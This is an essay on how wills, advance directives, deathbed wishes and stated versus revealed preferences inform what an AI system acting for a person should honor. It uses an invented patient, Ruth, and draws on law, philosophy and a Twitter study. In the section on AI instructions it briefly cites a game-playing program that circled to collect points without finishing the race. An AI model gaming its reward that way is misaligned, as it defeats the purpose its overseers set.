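# What Deathbed Wishes, Wills and Advance Directives Show About the Preferences AI Should Honor

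## Kinds of end-of-life statement and the standards for following them

An end-of-life statement is something a person says or writes, close to death or with death in mind, about what they value or what should happen to their body, their property or the people they leave behind. The common kinds are the deathbed wish, the will, the advance directive and the legacy letter, also called an ethical will. Families, doctors and courts have long had to decide how much weight to give such statements, and designers of AI systems now have to as well. Researchers have proposed programs that predict which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. An AI agent (a system that takes actions such as making payments or sending messages on someone's behalf) could also keep acting for its principal, the person it serves, after that person dies or can no longer instruct it.

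Any end-of-life statement raises a question of evidence, which is how much it shows about what the person wanted, and a question of authority, which is whether other people have to comply. These questions need separate answers because even a clear wish may not oblige anyone to follow it, and a document can be binding without expressing what the person really wanted.

Ruth, an invented person, is 78. She worked long hours and seldom saw her brother. Her will leaves most of her money to a river charity she never supported, and her advance directive refuses a feeding tube. From her hospital bed, she asks that the family house never be sold. How far these three statements bind anyone depends a good deal on where she lives, which could be England or any of several American states.

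### What each kind of statement can command

A deathbed wish is a request someone makes, usually aloud, when they expect to die soon. It needs no particular form or witness. Relatives may feel bound by it, and may be right to, but it usually has no legal force.

There are narrow exceptions for property. Some American states recognize a nuncupative, or spoken, will. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Nuncupative will* statute lets a person in their last sickness or in imminent peril of death declare a will before two witnesses, who must be present together and asked by the speaker to bear witness. If the speaker recovers, the will fails. New York limits spoken wills to service members and mariners, according to AllLaw. Indiana's rule, in Justia's *Nuncupative Will; Requisites; Limitations* (2024), covers only personal property, normally up to $1,000, and requires one of the witnesses to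 get the words into writing within 30 days. English law has an old doctrine of deathbed gifts, *donatio mortis causa*, taken from Roman law. The giver must be contemplating impending death, and the gift takes effect only if that death comes, according to the summary of the cases in Law Gazette's *King v Chiltern Dog Rescue and Redwings Horse Sanctuary*.

None of this helps Ruth's request much. A spoken will in Indiana could not transfer a house, and she is pleading with whoever owns the house next rather than giving it to anyone.

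A will is a document in which a person, the testator, directs who gets their property after death. In England and Wales a testator must be at least 18, and can make a will decades or days before death. The formalities are strict. Section 9 of the Wills Act 1837, quoted in the National Archives' text of *Kentfield v Wright*, requires writing, a signature, and two witnesses who are present together when the testator signs or acknowledges the signature. Testators have wide power over what they own, and nobody can demand their reasons. Sloan (2025), in *Borkowski's Law of Succession*, notes that a testator may be capricious. This power has limits, such as claims by dependants, but testators can leave money to a cause they never cared about before.

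An advance directive covers medical decisions and takes effect while its author is alive but can no longer decide. It may name a surrogate to decide in the author's place, give instructions, or both. A directive that gives instructions is called a living will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the examples of a person who does not want their life prolonged in a persistent vegetative state and a self-described fighter who wants life support to continue whatever happens.

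How much formality a directive needs depends on the place and on what is at stake. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse a specified treatment in advance, in everyday language and even by word of mouth. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the person must put the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if life is at risk. A refusal that meets these conditions has the same effect as one made at the time of treatment by a patient with capacity. It no longer applies if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances the person did not foresee have arisen and would have changed the decision. The Act's provisions on advance decisions let people refuse treatment but not demand it.

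The Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2024) is looser about form and broader in content. Any direction about a person's goals, preferences or wishes for their care counts as an instruction, written or not, but naming an agent (Delaware's word for a surrogate the patient appoints) still takes a signed record and a witness. The Act's optional form has a separate section on tube feeding, where Ruth could refuse a tube for particular conditions, such as permanent unconsciousness or an illness that will soon kill her. She could also mark a line that lets her agent apply her instructions flexibly. If she left it blank, the agent would have to follow her instructions even when something else seemed better for her.

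A legacy letter, or ethical will, passes on values, memories and advice. The practice is ancient. In Genesis, the dying Jacob gathers his sons, blesses them and tells them where to bury him, and Jewish families later made a written tradition of it. The physician Barry Baines, quoted in ABA Journal's *A Legacy of Values*, calls the ethical will "a bequeathing of values rather than valuables". Anyone can write one at any age. Sherwin (2024) notes in *Writing a ‘Legacy Letter’* that the writer can share it while alive or leave it to be read after death. It has no required form, and no one is obliged to act on it.

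There is little research on these letters. Neller, Towsley and McFarland (2021), in *Exploring the Concept of the Ethical Will*, searched 14 databases and included 51 documents, only six of them research articles. Writers mostly used the letters to be remembered, face mortality, make sense of their lives and tell others what mattered most. Ruth has not written a legacy letter, though one might have explained the river charity.

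### Preferences and capacity

A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference, a term from economics, is what a person's choices suggest they want. Ruth's working life suggests that she preferred her job to her brother's company, and her record of giving suggests that rivers did not matter to her. A considered preference is what a person wants after informed, unhurried reflection. Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so Ruth's family can only infer hers from what she says and what she has done. Where those disagree, they need a reason to trust one over the other.

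Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has it. Anyone who disputes this must show, on the balance of probabilities, that an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves the person unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Most theorists accept a similar list of abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives as choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation means, at a minimum, believing that the facts apply to oneself. A patient who can recite the prognosis for her disease but insists that she does not have it has understanding without appreciation.

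Capacity depends on the decision being made. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* gives the example of someone with advanced dementia who may be able to choose the day's food but not to decide about resuscitation. The Delaware General Assembly set different tests for giving an instruction and naming an agent. A person giving an instruction must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits, while a person naming an agent need only recognize who the agent is and understand their relationship in general terms. Ruth might therefore be too ill to revise her refusal of the tube but still well enough to choose who will speak for her.

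The standard for mental capacity is low by design. English law forbids treating people as incapable merely because they decide unwisely, and courts can also be generous to testators. In *Hughes v Pritchard* (2022), which Sloan describes, a man with moderately severe dementia changed his will after one of his sons died. The doctor who assessed him found no problem with his capacity, but mistakenly believed the changes were minor. The trial judge held that the man had lacked capacity, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It gave considerable weight to the doctor and to the solicitor who had taken detailed instructions, and held that a testator does not have to justify a change of mind.

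A finding of capacity establishes who gets to decide, but it is weak evidence that the person has thought the preference through. If a woman with capacity completes a directive in five minutes, it binds as firmly as one she pondered for a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a competent decision is an autonomous one.

### Deciding for someone who has lost capacity

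When a patient cannot decide, the law usually has a surrogate apply three standards in order. The surrogate first follows any advance directive that covers the decision. If there is none, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made, based on the patient's past values and choices. If the surrogate knows too little to do that, or the patient never had the capacity to decide, the surrogate uses the best interests standard and chooses what is good for the patient.

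The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this order to respect for autonomy. Doctors defer to a competent patient's refusal even when they think it harmful. The argument is that if this deference matters, it should not end when the patient falls unconscious, and the nearest substitute is to follow or reconstruct the patient's own decision. The best-interests standard rests on beneficence instead. Decision-makers have traditionally applied it generically, asking what a reasonable person would want and considering comfort, freedom from pain and recovery of function. The concept doesn't require this generic approach, since what is best for Ruth may depend heavily on what she in particular cares about.

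Suppose Ruth loses capacity and can no longer swallow. She refused a feeding tube in her directive, so her surrogate refuses it. If she then develops pneumonia and the directive doesn't mention antibiotics, the surrogate must work out what she would have chosen. Her refusal of the tube is only weak evidence, because people's reasons for refusing a tube may not apply to a week of antibiotics. A surrogate who had never met her, and could find nobody who had, would have to weigh her comfort and her chances of recovery.

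Statutes vary this scheme. California's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4714*, combines the first two steps. The surrogate follows the patient's instructions and other known wishes, and otherwise decides according to the patient's best interest, considering the patient's personal values. Delaware's rule is similar, but at the best-interest stage the surrogate must give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, with or without words.

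England and Wales depart further from the order. There, the best-interests standard governs every decision made for a person without capacity, except those already settled by a valid advance refusal. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that the Act leaves "best interests" undefined because the range of decisions is so wide. The decision-maker must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the person's past and present wishes and feelings, any relevant written statement they made with capacity, and the beliefs and values likely to have influenced them. If Ruth had told friends that she would never want antibiotics in this state, an English decision-maker would have to consider that, whereas a Californian surrogate who knew of it would have to act on it. If she had refused the tube in writing but never had the refusal witnessed, it would not bind her English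 doctors, but they would still have to take it into account.

Both approaches raise the fewest problems when the patient has no present wishes that conflict with the earlier ones. Patients with dementia often do have conflicting wishes, and Ronald Dworkin's argument for honoring the earlier ones has drawn sustained criticism.

### When evidence and authority come apart

A statement can be excellent evidence of what a person wanted and still have no legal force. In 1933 the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division considered a document that a woman had signed as her will. The court did not doubt that she intended it as her will, or that she and her witnesses had tried to execute it properly, but it held that it could not admit the document to probate if any required step was missing or unproved. English law allows the same result. The Law Commission's *Recommendations to modernise wills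 law to promote testamentary freedom*, published in May 2025, would make it less common by letting courts treat a document or recording as a valid will where the person's intentions are clear. Even that reform would do little for a wish like Ruth's about the house, though that wish may be the most heartfelt thing she has said to anyone.

The reverse happened to June Fairbrother. In 1998 she made a will leaving her house to animal charities, in keeping with her well-known love of animals, according to Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal Revisits The Law On Donatio Mortis Causa* (2015). Years later, frail but in reasonable health, she handed her nephew the title deeds and told him the house would be his when she died, according to ICLR's *King v Dubrey*. She also made several defective attempts at new wills in his favor. She died a few months after handing over the deeds. The Court of Appeal held that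 she had not been contemplating impending death in the sense the doctrine requires, so the gift failed and the house passed under the old will, which was by then poor evidence of what she wanted done with it.

There is a decent argument for such results. The person who could settle the matter is dead, and those who report her last words may stand to inherit because of them. The Court of Appeal stressed that deathbed gifts invite fraudulent claims, and Law Gazette notes that it firmly insisted on keeping the doctrine within strict limits. Formal rules keep out false claims, but they also exclude some genuine wishes. The risk of fraud is therefore a reason to enforce the 1998 will, but not evidence that Fairbrother still wanted the charities to have her house.

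If Ruth lost capacity in England, an attorney managing her money under a lasting power of attorney could give to the river charity only if she had given to it herself or might have been expected to, and only in a reasonable amount. She never gave it anything, so the attorney would have little evidence except her will that she might have been expected to. When she dies, the same will directs most of her money to the charity, and her executor doesn't need to ask whether anyone would have expected the gift. Neither rule settles whether what she wrote in her will or the fact that she never gave while alive is the better guide to what she cared about.

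## Whether considered statements or everyday behavior better show what a person wants

Ruth's will and her giving record conflict on the river charity. People who trust the will usually assume she thought hard about it, while those who trust the giving record assume that what she did with money she could have spent on herself shows what she cared about.

### The argument for statements

The case for trusting the will goes like this:

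1. Everyday behavior reflects habit, temptation, constraint and ignorance as well as values.
2. Reflection corrects for some of these.
3. So a statement that someone makes after reflection tracks her values better than her everyday behavior does.

Behavior reflects more than values. Ruth may have worked long hours to pay her mortgage, then kept working them out of habit after she paid it off. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, lists other reasons people choose things that harm them, including addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting, which means giving far too much weight to whatever is available now. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible.

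But some of these distortions affect statements just as badly. The woman in Sobel's example would sincerely say that she wanted to marry him. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Gabriel quotes, observed that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. They would presumably ask for less as well as choose less. If Ruth gave up on her brother decades ago and stopped missing him, she might leave him out of a thoughtful letter for the same reason she left him out of her weekends.

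Temptation and constraint are different because they act mainly at the moment of choice, so someone writing at a desk can often set them aside. Habit is a mixed case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can act from habit to avoid laborious planning when time is short. A habit may therefore preserve a decision the person once made with some care.

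Reflection corrects some errors, since someone planning her will can take a month over it, ask questions and change her mind. But it also introduces others. People who sit down to describe their values have an audience, even if it is only themselves, and may describe the person they would like to be. The philosopher Peter Railton remarks in *Moral Realism* (1986) that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses. Many formal statements also involve hardly any reflection, such as an advance directive that someone completes in five minutes.

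The premises show only that reflective statements are free of some errors found in behavior. To conclude that these statements are more accurate overall, we must also assume that reflection doesn't introduce errors that are just as bad, which is true of only some statements.

Behavior also has advantages over statements. Choices usually involve giving something up. A monthly donation would have left Ruth with less to spend, whereas the clause in her will takes effect only after she dies, when she can't miss the money. People also make many choices. Her brother can learn very little from one weekend at the office, but hundreds are unlikely to be chance. And a long record is hard to fake. Ruth could talk movingly about rivers for ten minutes to impress a visitor, but she would be unlikely to donate for forty years just to do that.

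These advantages have limits. A choice that requires sacrifice shows how much someone wanted a thing compared with what she had to give up for it. If Ruth was saving in case she needed a nursing home, she might have given nothing to a cause she loved until her will, when she could first afford to be generous. Hundreds of weekends at the office are weaker evidence of what someone wants if she worked them all to pay the same mortgage. People can also fake behavior, for example by donating for the publicity.

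### Revealed preference theory

Economists built a theory on this trust in behavior. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). In the simplest version, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she ever chooses X when she could have had Y. This works only if her choices are consistent, and the usual requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if she chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y and reject X when both are available on another occasion.

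Sensible people break this rule. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna can have the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An economist who had only a list of her choices would have to conclude that adding the orange reversed her preference between the apple and nothing. Anyone who knows about table manners can see that she wanted the apple both times.

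Sen (1993) concluded from such cases, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Ruth's family likewise has to interpret her bank statements before treating the missing donations as evidence of indifference, and what she said about money is an obvious guide.

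Sen had made a broader complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977), that economists used a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, her moral judgments and her actual choices. He thought someone who had no use for these distinctions would be a fool: "The purely economic man is indeed close to being a social moron" (quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, 2012). Sen also distinguished sympathy, when someone else's welfare affects a person's own, from commitment, when people do what they think right even though it leaves them worse off. A gift to a charity that will never do anything for Ruth looks more like commitment than self-interest, and her record of buying things for herself is a poor guide to her commitments.

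Behavior is also of little use for choices a person has never faced. Gabriel makes this point about emergencies, and it applies to most medical decisions near death. Ruth has never had to choose between a feeding tube and dying without one. Her family can reason from how she dealt with earlier illnesses, but her directive is nearly all the direct evidence they have. It is imperfect, since people can change their minds about treatment once they are ill.

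A behaviorist can reply that signing a will is also behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat a person's answers to questions as verbal behavior, on a par with everything else she does. This preserves the theory, but Ruth's family still has to decide how much weight to give one kind of behavior against another.

### Desires about desires

Sen suggested letting people rank whole rankings of preferences. A smoker may choose a cigarette every time and still wish she preferred not to. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had similarly argued that people can want to want something, and that an addict may act on a craving he wishes he didn't have.

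This gives people who trust statements a better argument than the one about correcting errors. The smoker is not mistaken about cigarettes. She buys them knowing what they cost and what they do. A perfect record of her behavior would show her craving but almost nothing about her attitude to it, which she would probably have to put into words. If Ruth kept going to the office and hated herself for it, only something she said or wrote would be likely to show that she did.

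A higher-order desire is not necessarily the better evidence of what a person wants. Imagine a man whose parents taught him that music is a waste of time. He plays the piano every evening, feels guilty about it and tells his children that he wishes he had never started. His playing may well be better evidence of what he values than his stated regret. Families hear such regrets near the end of life, when fear, pain and the presence of relatives can also affect what people say.

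### What a better-informed person would want

Several philosophers have tried to describe what people would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. Richard Brandt's test was whether a desire would persist after the person had repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

In Railton's version, an improved self advises the actual person. The improved self, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons flawlessly about means and ends. What is good for the actual person, A, is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

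Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would advise the actual person to want, rather than what the informed version wants for himself, because people with different knowledge can benefit from different things. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood gives an example from James Griffin, who might love caviar if he had trained his palate. He hasn't, so giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him, and an adviser who knew this could recommend something else. But the adviser might also despise the less informed Griffin and want things to go badly for him. Heathwood points out that if we stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Griffin, the theory uses the idea of a person's good to explain what a person's good is.

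Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. First, a person may not care what her ideal adviser thinks. The adviser needs emotional capacities that she may lack, and if she has no empathy, the recommendations of someone full of it may not move her. Second, the adviser may be impossible. To compare a life of close attention to other people with a life of resolute obtuseness, the adviser would have to appreciate each as someone living it would. Rosati argued that anyone so adaptable would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin thought Rosati had shown that the idea was troublesome, but not that it was impossible.

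Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 summarizes four of his objections. First, people's outlooks change, so each person has a different ideal adviser for each time of life, and these advisers may disagree. Second, if the adviser has to live through each possible life and forget it before starting the next, she may be unable to judge those lives fairly when all the memories return. Third, the process may drive her mad. Fourth, an adviser who has known perfection might conclude that the limited person she advises would be better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury against life before it.

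Velleman (1988) challenged Brandt's version in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. The same information can be presented in more than one way, which is a problem for any test that relies on vivid information. A surgeon can tell Ruth that seven in ten patients survive an operation or that three in ten die. Both statements are true. She may want the operation after hearing one and refuse it after hearing the other, and it isn't clear which reaction is the informed one.

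Most of these objections apply to theories that define a person's good by what she would want with complete information. Ruth's family needs a less demanding standard. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which a fully informed person knows only what she is capable of knowing, and Rosati writes of ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A preference formed under those conditions is close to a considered preference. Few people are free of distress on their deathbeds, but someone who plans a will in good health may well meet both conditions.

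The post co-written by crazy88 discusses coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. It also distinguishes defining what is valuable to someone from finding it out. A method for finding it out can be useful even if it is only roughly right. Sobel's problem of the many advisers remains a practical one, however, because Ruth at 50 and Ruth at 78 might each have reflected carefully and reached different views about the house. The post suggests simulating several versions of a person and letting them vote and trade, but Ruth's family can do little more than read what she wrote at different ages.

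### Preferences that people construct when asked

So far we have assumed that Ruth has a preference for her family to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often have no settled preference until someone asks, and then form one on the spot. In their best-known experiments, people tended to choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but to put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. If they had a fixed preference between the bets, they should have ranked them the same way both times.

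The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly wrote that people give reasons their weights while deciding, rather than starting with weights already set. The process of deciding, in his words as quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them".

This view casts doubt on both statements and behavior, since a solicitor's questions can shape what a person says and a shop's layout can shape what she buys. But it doesn't follow that people make up their answers from nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as safety and kindness, then works out, where she can, how to trade these off in the case at hand, and finally decides. Sometimes she will find no acceptable trade-off between two values, and then she may have no preference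 to report.

If that is right, a statement that includes reasons is more useful than a bare instruction. Ruth's refusal of a feeding tube was weak evidence about antibiotics because nobody knew why she had refused it. If she had written that she dreaded being kept alive unconscious, her surrogate could have applied that reason when deciding whether to treat her pneumonia.

On the constructed view, a person's statement can also have authority without being good evidence of what they wanted before they made it. Perhaps Ruth had no opinion about rivers until her solicitor asked who should get the rest of her money, and the charity was the first thing that came to mind. In that case the will is poor evidence of a lifelong attachment, though it may still have been her decision to make.

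### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show how much the quantity of evidence matters. Suppose Ruth's family rates, from 0 to 10, how strongly she wants, on reflection, to support the river charity. They make one estimate from her behavior and another from her will. Each estimate can contain a systematic error, which pushes every observation of that kind in the same direction. For example, saving for a nursing home would have reduced her giving every year. Each can also contain momentary errors, which vary between occasions. The error sizes used here are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the family has no other information.

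Let the systematic error in behavior have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 2. Ruth made so many choices that the momentary errors average out, leaving a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4. The will is a single statement, with a systematic error of 1.5 and a momentary error of 1.5. The variances of independent errors add up, so the will's total variance is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. To combine the estimates as accurately as possible, the family should weight each one by the inverse of its variance:

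Weight on behavior = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/4.5) ≈ 0.53

Weight on the will = (1/4.5) ÷ (1/4 + 1/4.5) ≈ 0.47

If her behavior suggests a 1 and her will suggests an 8, the combined estimate is about 4.3.

Suppose that Ruth also wrote a letter about the charity on another day. The will and the letter share a systematic error, but their momentary errors partly cancel out, which halves the momentary part of the variance to 1.125. The two statements together have a variance of 3.375, and their weight rises to 0.54. If the letter agrees with the will, the estimate rises to about 4.8. Another ten years of the same bank statements would change nothing, because they would all contain the same systematic error.

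A different kind of behavior would help, however, such as how Ruth spent her time after she retired. That evidence might also mislead, but for other reasons. If its error were as large as the error in her giving and independent of it, averaging the two would halve the variance for behavior to 2, and behavior would get a weight of 0.69 against the will alone. In the same way, a letter adds most when Ruth writes it in a different mood and without the same solicitor beside her.

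The weights depend heavily on the assumed errors. If the systematic error in behavior were 3 instead of 2, the will alone would get a weight of 0.67. The family can't measure these errors, so they can't use the calculation to decide how much to trust the will. It does show that they should look for a second statement from another occasion or a record of what Ruth did when her usual constraints were gone.

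The family should also be suspicious of a gap as wide as the 7 points between 1 and 8. If the errors were the size they first assumed, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and this gap is well over twice that. One source may be much less accurate than they assumed. Or the sources may measure different things, if Ruth wanted to keep her money while she might need it and leave it to the rivers afterwards. In that case, the average of 4.3 describes neither preference well, and the family should accept both findings instead of averaging them.

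### How AI systems infer what people want

AI designers use similar evidence. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. In the inverse version, the system observes someone's actions and infers what reward she seems to be pursuing.

Because people make mistakes, the usual model allows for some randomness. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option *c* rises with how good the option is for the person:

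P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by 2 units, she picks it about 88 percent of the time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic as well as random. Ruth's family has the same difficulty with the bank statements. If a system treated her mistakes as random, each late night at the office would make it more confident that she preferred work to her brother.

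Gabriel raises a deeper problem, taken from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, that any behavior is optimal for many different reward functions. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, or she may value buying fruit in exactly that sequence. Her purchases even fit the hypothesis that she is deliberately and skillfully frustrating her own preferences. To rule out such explanations, designers have to assume something about how people make decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. On that approach, decisions that someone made after longer deliberation count for more, which is a reason for an AI system to give extra weight to a carefully considered will.

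Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers by comparing them, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the model to score well by that program's predictions. These ratings are a narrow kind of stated preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters typically judge something like how well an answer follows the instructions, which reveals little about what they want for their own lives.

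A person can also tell the system what to do, but instructions can fail when a system follows them too literally. Gabriel describes a program trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI system that took Ruth's wish about the house literally would refuse to sell it even if the roof had fallen in and her relatives were desperate to sell.

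Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow, and finds problems with all of them.

| Target | What the AI does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literal obedience can defeat the person's purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her behavior suggests she prefers | People choose things that harm them, and rare situations leave little data |
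| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences she actually shows, and informed people can still want to do harm |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for her | What is best for her may wrong someone else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Philosophers dispute whether objective values exist, so in practice the AI would follow beliefs about value |

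The law's standards for surrogates overlap with this list. A surrogate who follows an advance directive acts on both the patient's instructions and intentions. Substituted judgment is close to informed preferences, and the best-interests standard resembles well-being. None of the standards requires the surrogate simply to continue the patient's past behavior. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a similar shift among AI researchers, with an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough because people's choices can be misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

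### A test on Twitter

Social media companies can observe what people click on and ask them what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of preference among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

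Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so their behavior favored the algorithm. The survey results were more mixed. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets higher overall, but by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Across all topics, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the political ones showed more hostility to the other side, by 0.24.

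So the two kinds of evidence roughly matched for most tweets but differed for political tweets, which can hold people's attention by making them angry without pleasing them. This fits the view that temptation distorts behavior. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reanalyzes the same data, discusses the standard defense of ranking algorithms, that they may only reflect what users have taught them to show. But if users had deliberately taught the algorithm to pick these political tweets, they should have rated them in the survey at least as highly as the political tweets in the chronological feed.

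The study gives less support to the view that people's statements are wiser than their clicks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same.

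The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and with so few tweets to choose from, there may not have been many civil ones from the other side. Their ratings were also stated preferences given quickly, as yes, no or indifferent, in a long survey, so they are a weak guide to what a person would write after months of thought.

### Using statements to interpret behavior

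Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should treat preferences as information about a person's values and aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty, hesitates to assume that a preference from one setting applies in another, and leaves hard choices to the person it serves. Much of this works only while that person can answer questions, which Ruth may soon be unable to do.

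*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are more than a means to something else. The definition is useful partly because researchers can ask people for choices they made according to their values. While Ruth can still answer, her family could ask which of her own choices she stands by, which would make both kinds of evidence more useful. She might pick the decades of work and say she was proud of them, or she might pick the one summer she spent with her brother. Her answer would be a statement, with the weaknesses that statements have, but her family would learn from it which parts of her record to count.

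## What deathbed wishes and regrets show

Suppose Ruth tells her family from her hospital bed that she wishes she had worked less and seen more of her brother. Many people would take this more seriously than if she had said it at 50. The usual reason, as the philosopher Neil Levy states it, is that the prospect of imminent death might lift people above petty squabbles and the pursuit of money and status, and let them see what makes a life worthwhile.

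In *Death*, Ismael argues that people now lose their sense that life is finite because they live apart from the old and hide the dying in hospitals. A dying person can't avoid knowing that it is. The Abigail Adams Institute's *The Art of Dying Reconsidered* adds that someone on a deathbed can consider a whole life at once and see each decision in the context of the others. At 78, Ruth knows how many weekends she gave up, one at a time, at 50.

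But the argument also assumes that dying distorts judgment less than ambition did. People who cite deathbed regrets seldom defend that assumption, and they often rely on a list that was never meant to support it.

### Bronnie Ware's list

Bronnie Ware, an Australian, spent several years caring for people in the last weeks of their lives. She wrote about their regrets on her blog and then in a 2011 book, *The Top Five Regrets of the Dying*. Her list of regrets was popular before the book came out. In *contemplating my deathbed*, Smith (2010) describes receiving it from a friend through Twitter. He called it "enormously useful information" and reckoned that at 58 he still had time to avoid the regrets.

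Ware's own text, reprinted in AARP's *5 Top Regrets of the Dying*, gives the five in order. Her patients wished they had:

1. had the courage to live a life true to themselves
2. not worked so hard
3. had the courage to express their feelings
4. stayed in touch with their friends
5. let themselves be happier.

She had looked after these patients at home for their last three to twelve weeks. The themes came up when someone asked them what they regretted or would have done differently. She writes that every man she nursed regretted working so hard.

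That is nearly all she says about her method. Silicon Canals points out that she had no sample, protocol, comparison group or counts, and that she herself has said the list is definitely not academic research. Readers also can't easily separate what her patients said from what she concluded. Under the regret about work, for example, she advises readers to simplify their lives so that they need less income.

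Other writers have been less careful than Ware. Freethink's *Sooner or later we all face death* describes her as a nurse who interviewed scores of people, and *Existential Suffering in Palliative Care*, a scholarly review, cites her book for the common regrets of palliative care patients. Newer lists have the same weakness. Mikhail (2025), in *These are the top 3 regrets at the end of life*, reports the conclusions of Suzanne O'Brien, a death doula (someone who supports the dying without giving medical care) who has sat with over 1,000 dying people. Unless someone recorded what each person said, nobody can tell how common any regret was.

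In *Deathbed Regret Is Far*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that his wife, a hospice social worker, had supported about 5,000 dying patients over ten years and couldn't recall one who spontaneously expressed a general regret about life. Some apologized to particular people, and others were sorry they would never make a planned trip. This is an anecdote too, and she may have forgotten some cases, but unlike Ware, she asked patients to tell her about their lives. People asked what they regret will usually try to think of something, and they may form the regret while answering.

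Hanson also suspects that many of these answers are disguised boasts, like a job applicant's confession that he works too hard. A father who says he spent too long at the office is also telling his children how much he gave up for them.

Researchers have asked seriously ill people what matters to them at the end of life, which is a different question from what they regret. In a national survey published by Karen Steinhauser and colleagues in 2000 and described by Silicon Canals, freedom from pain ranked highest of nine attributes and dying at home ranked lowest. Patients cared more than their doctors did about being mentally aware, not burdening others, settling their funeral arrangements and coming to peace with God, all of which concern the time they had left.

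### Objections to the wisdom of the dying

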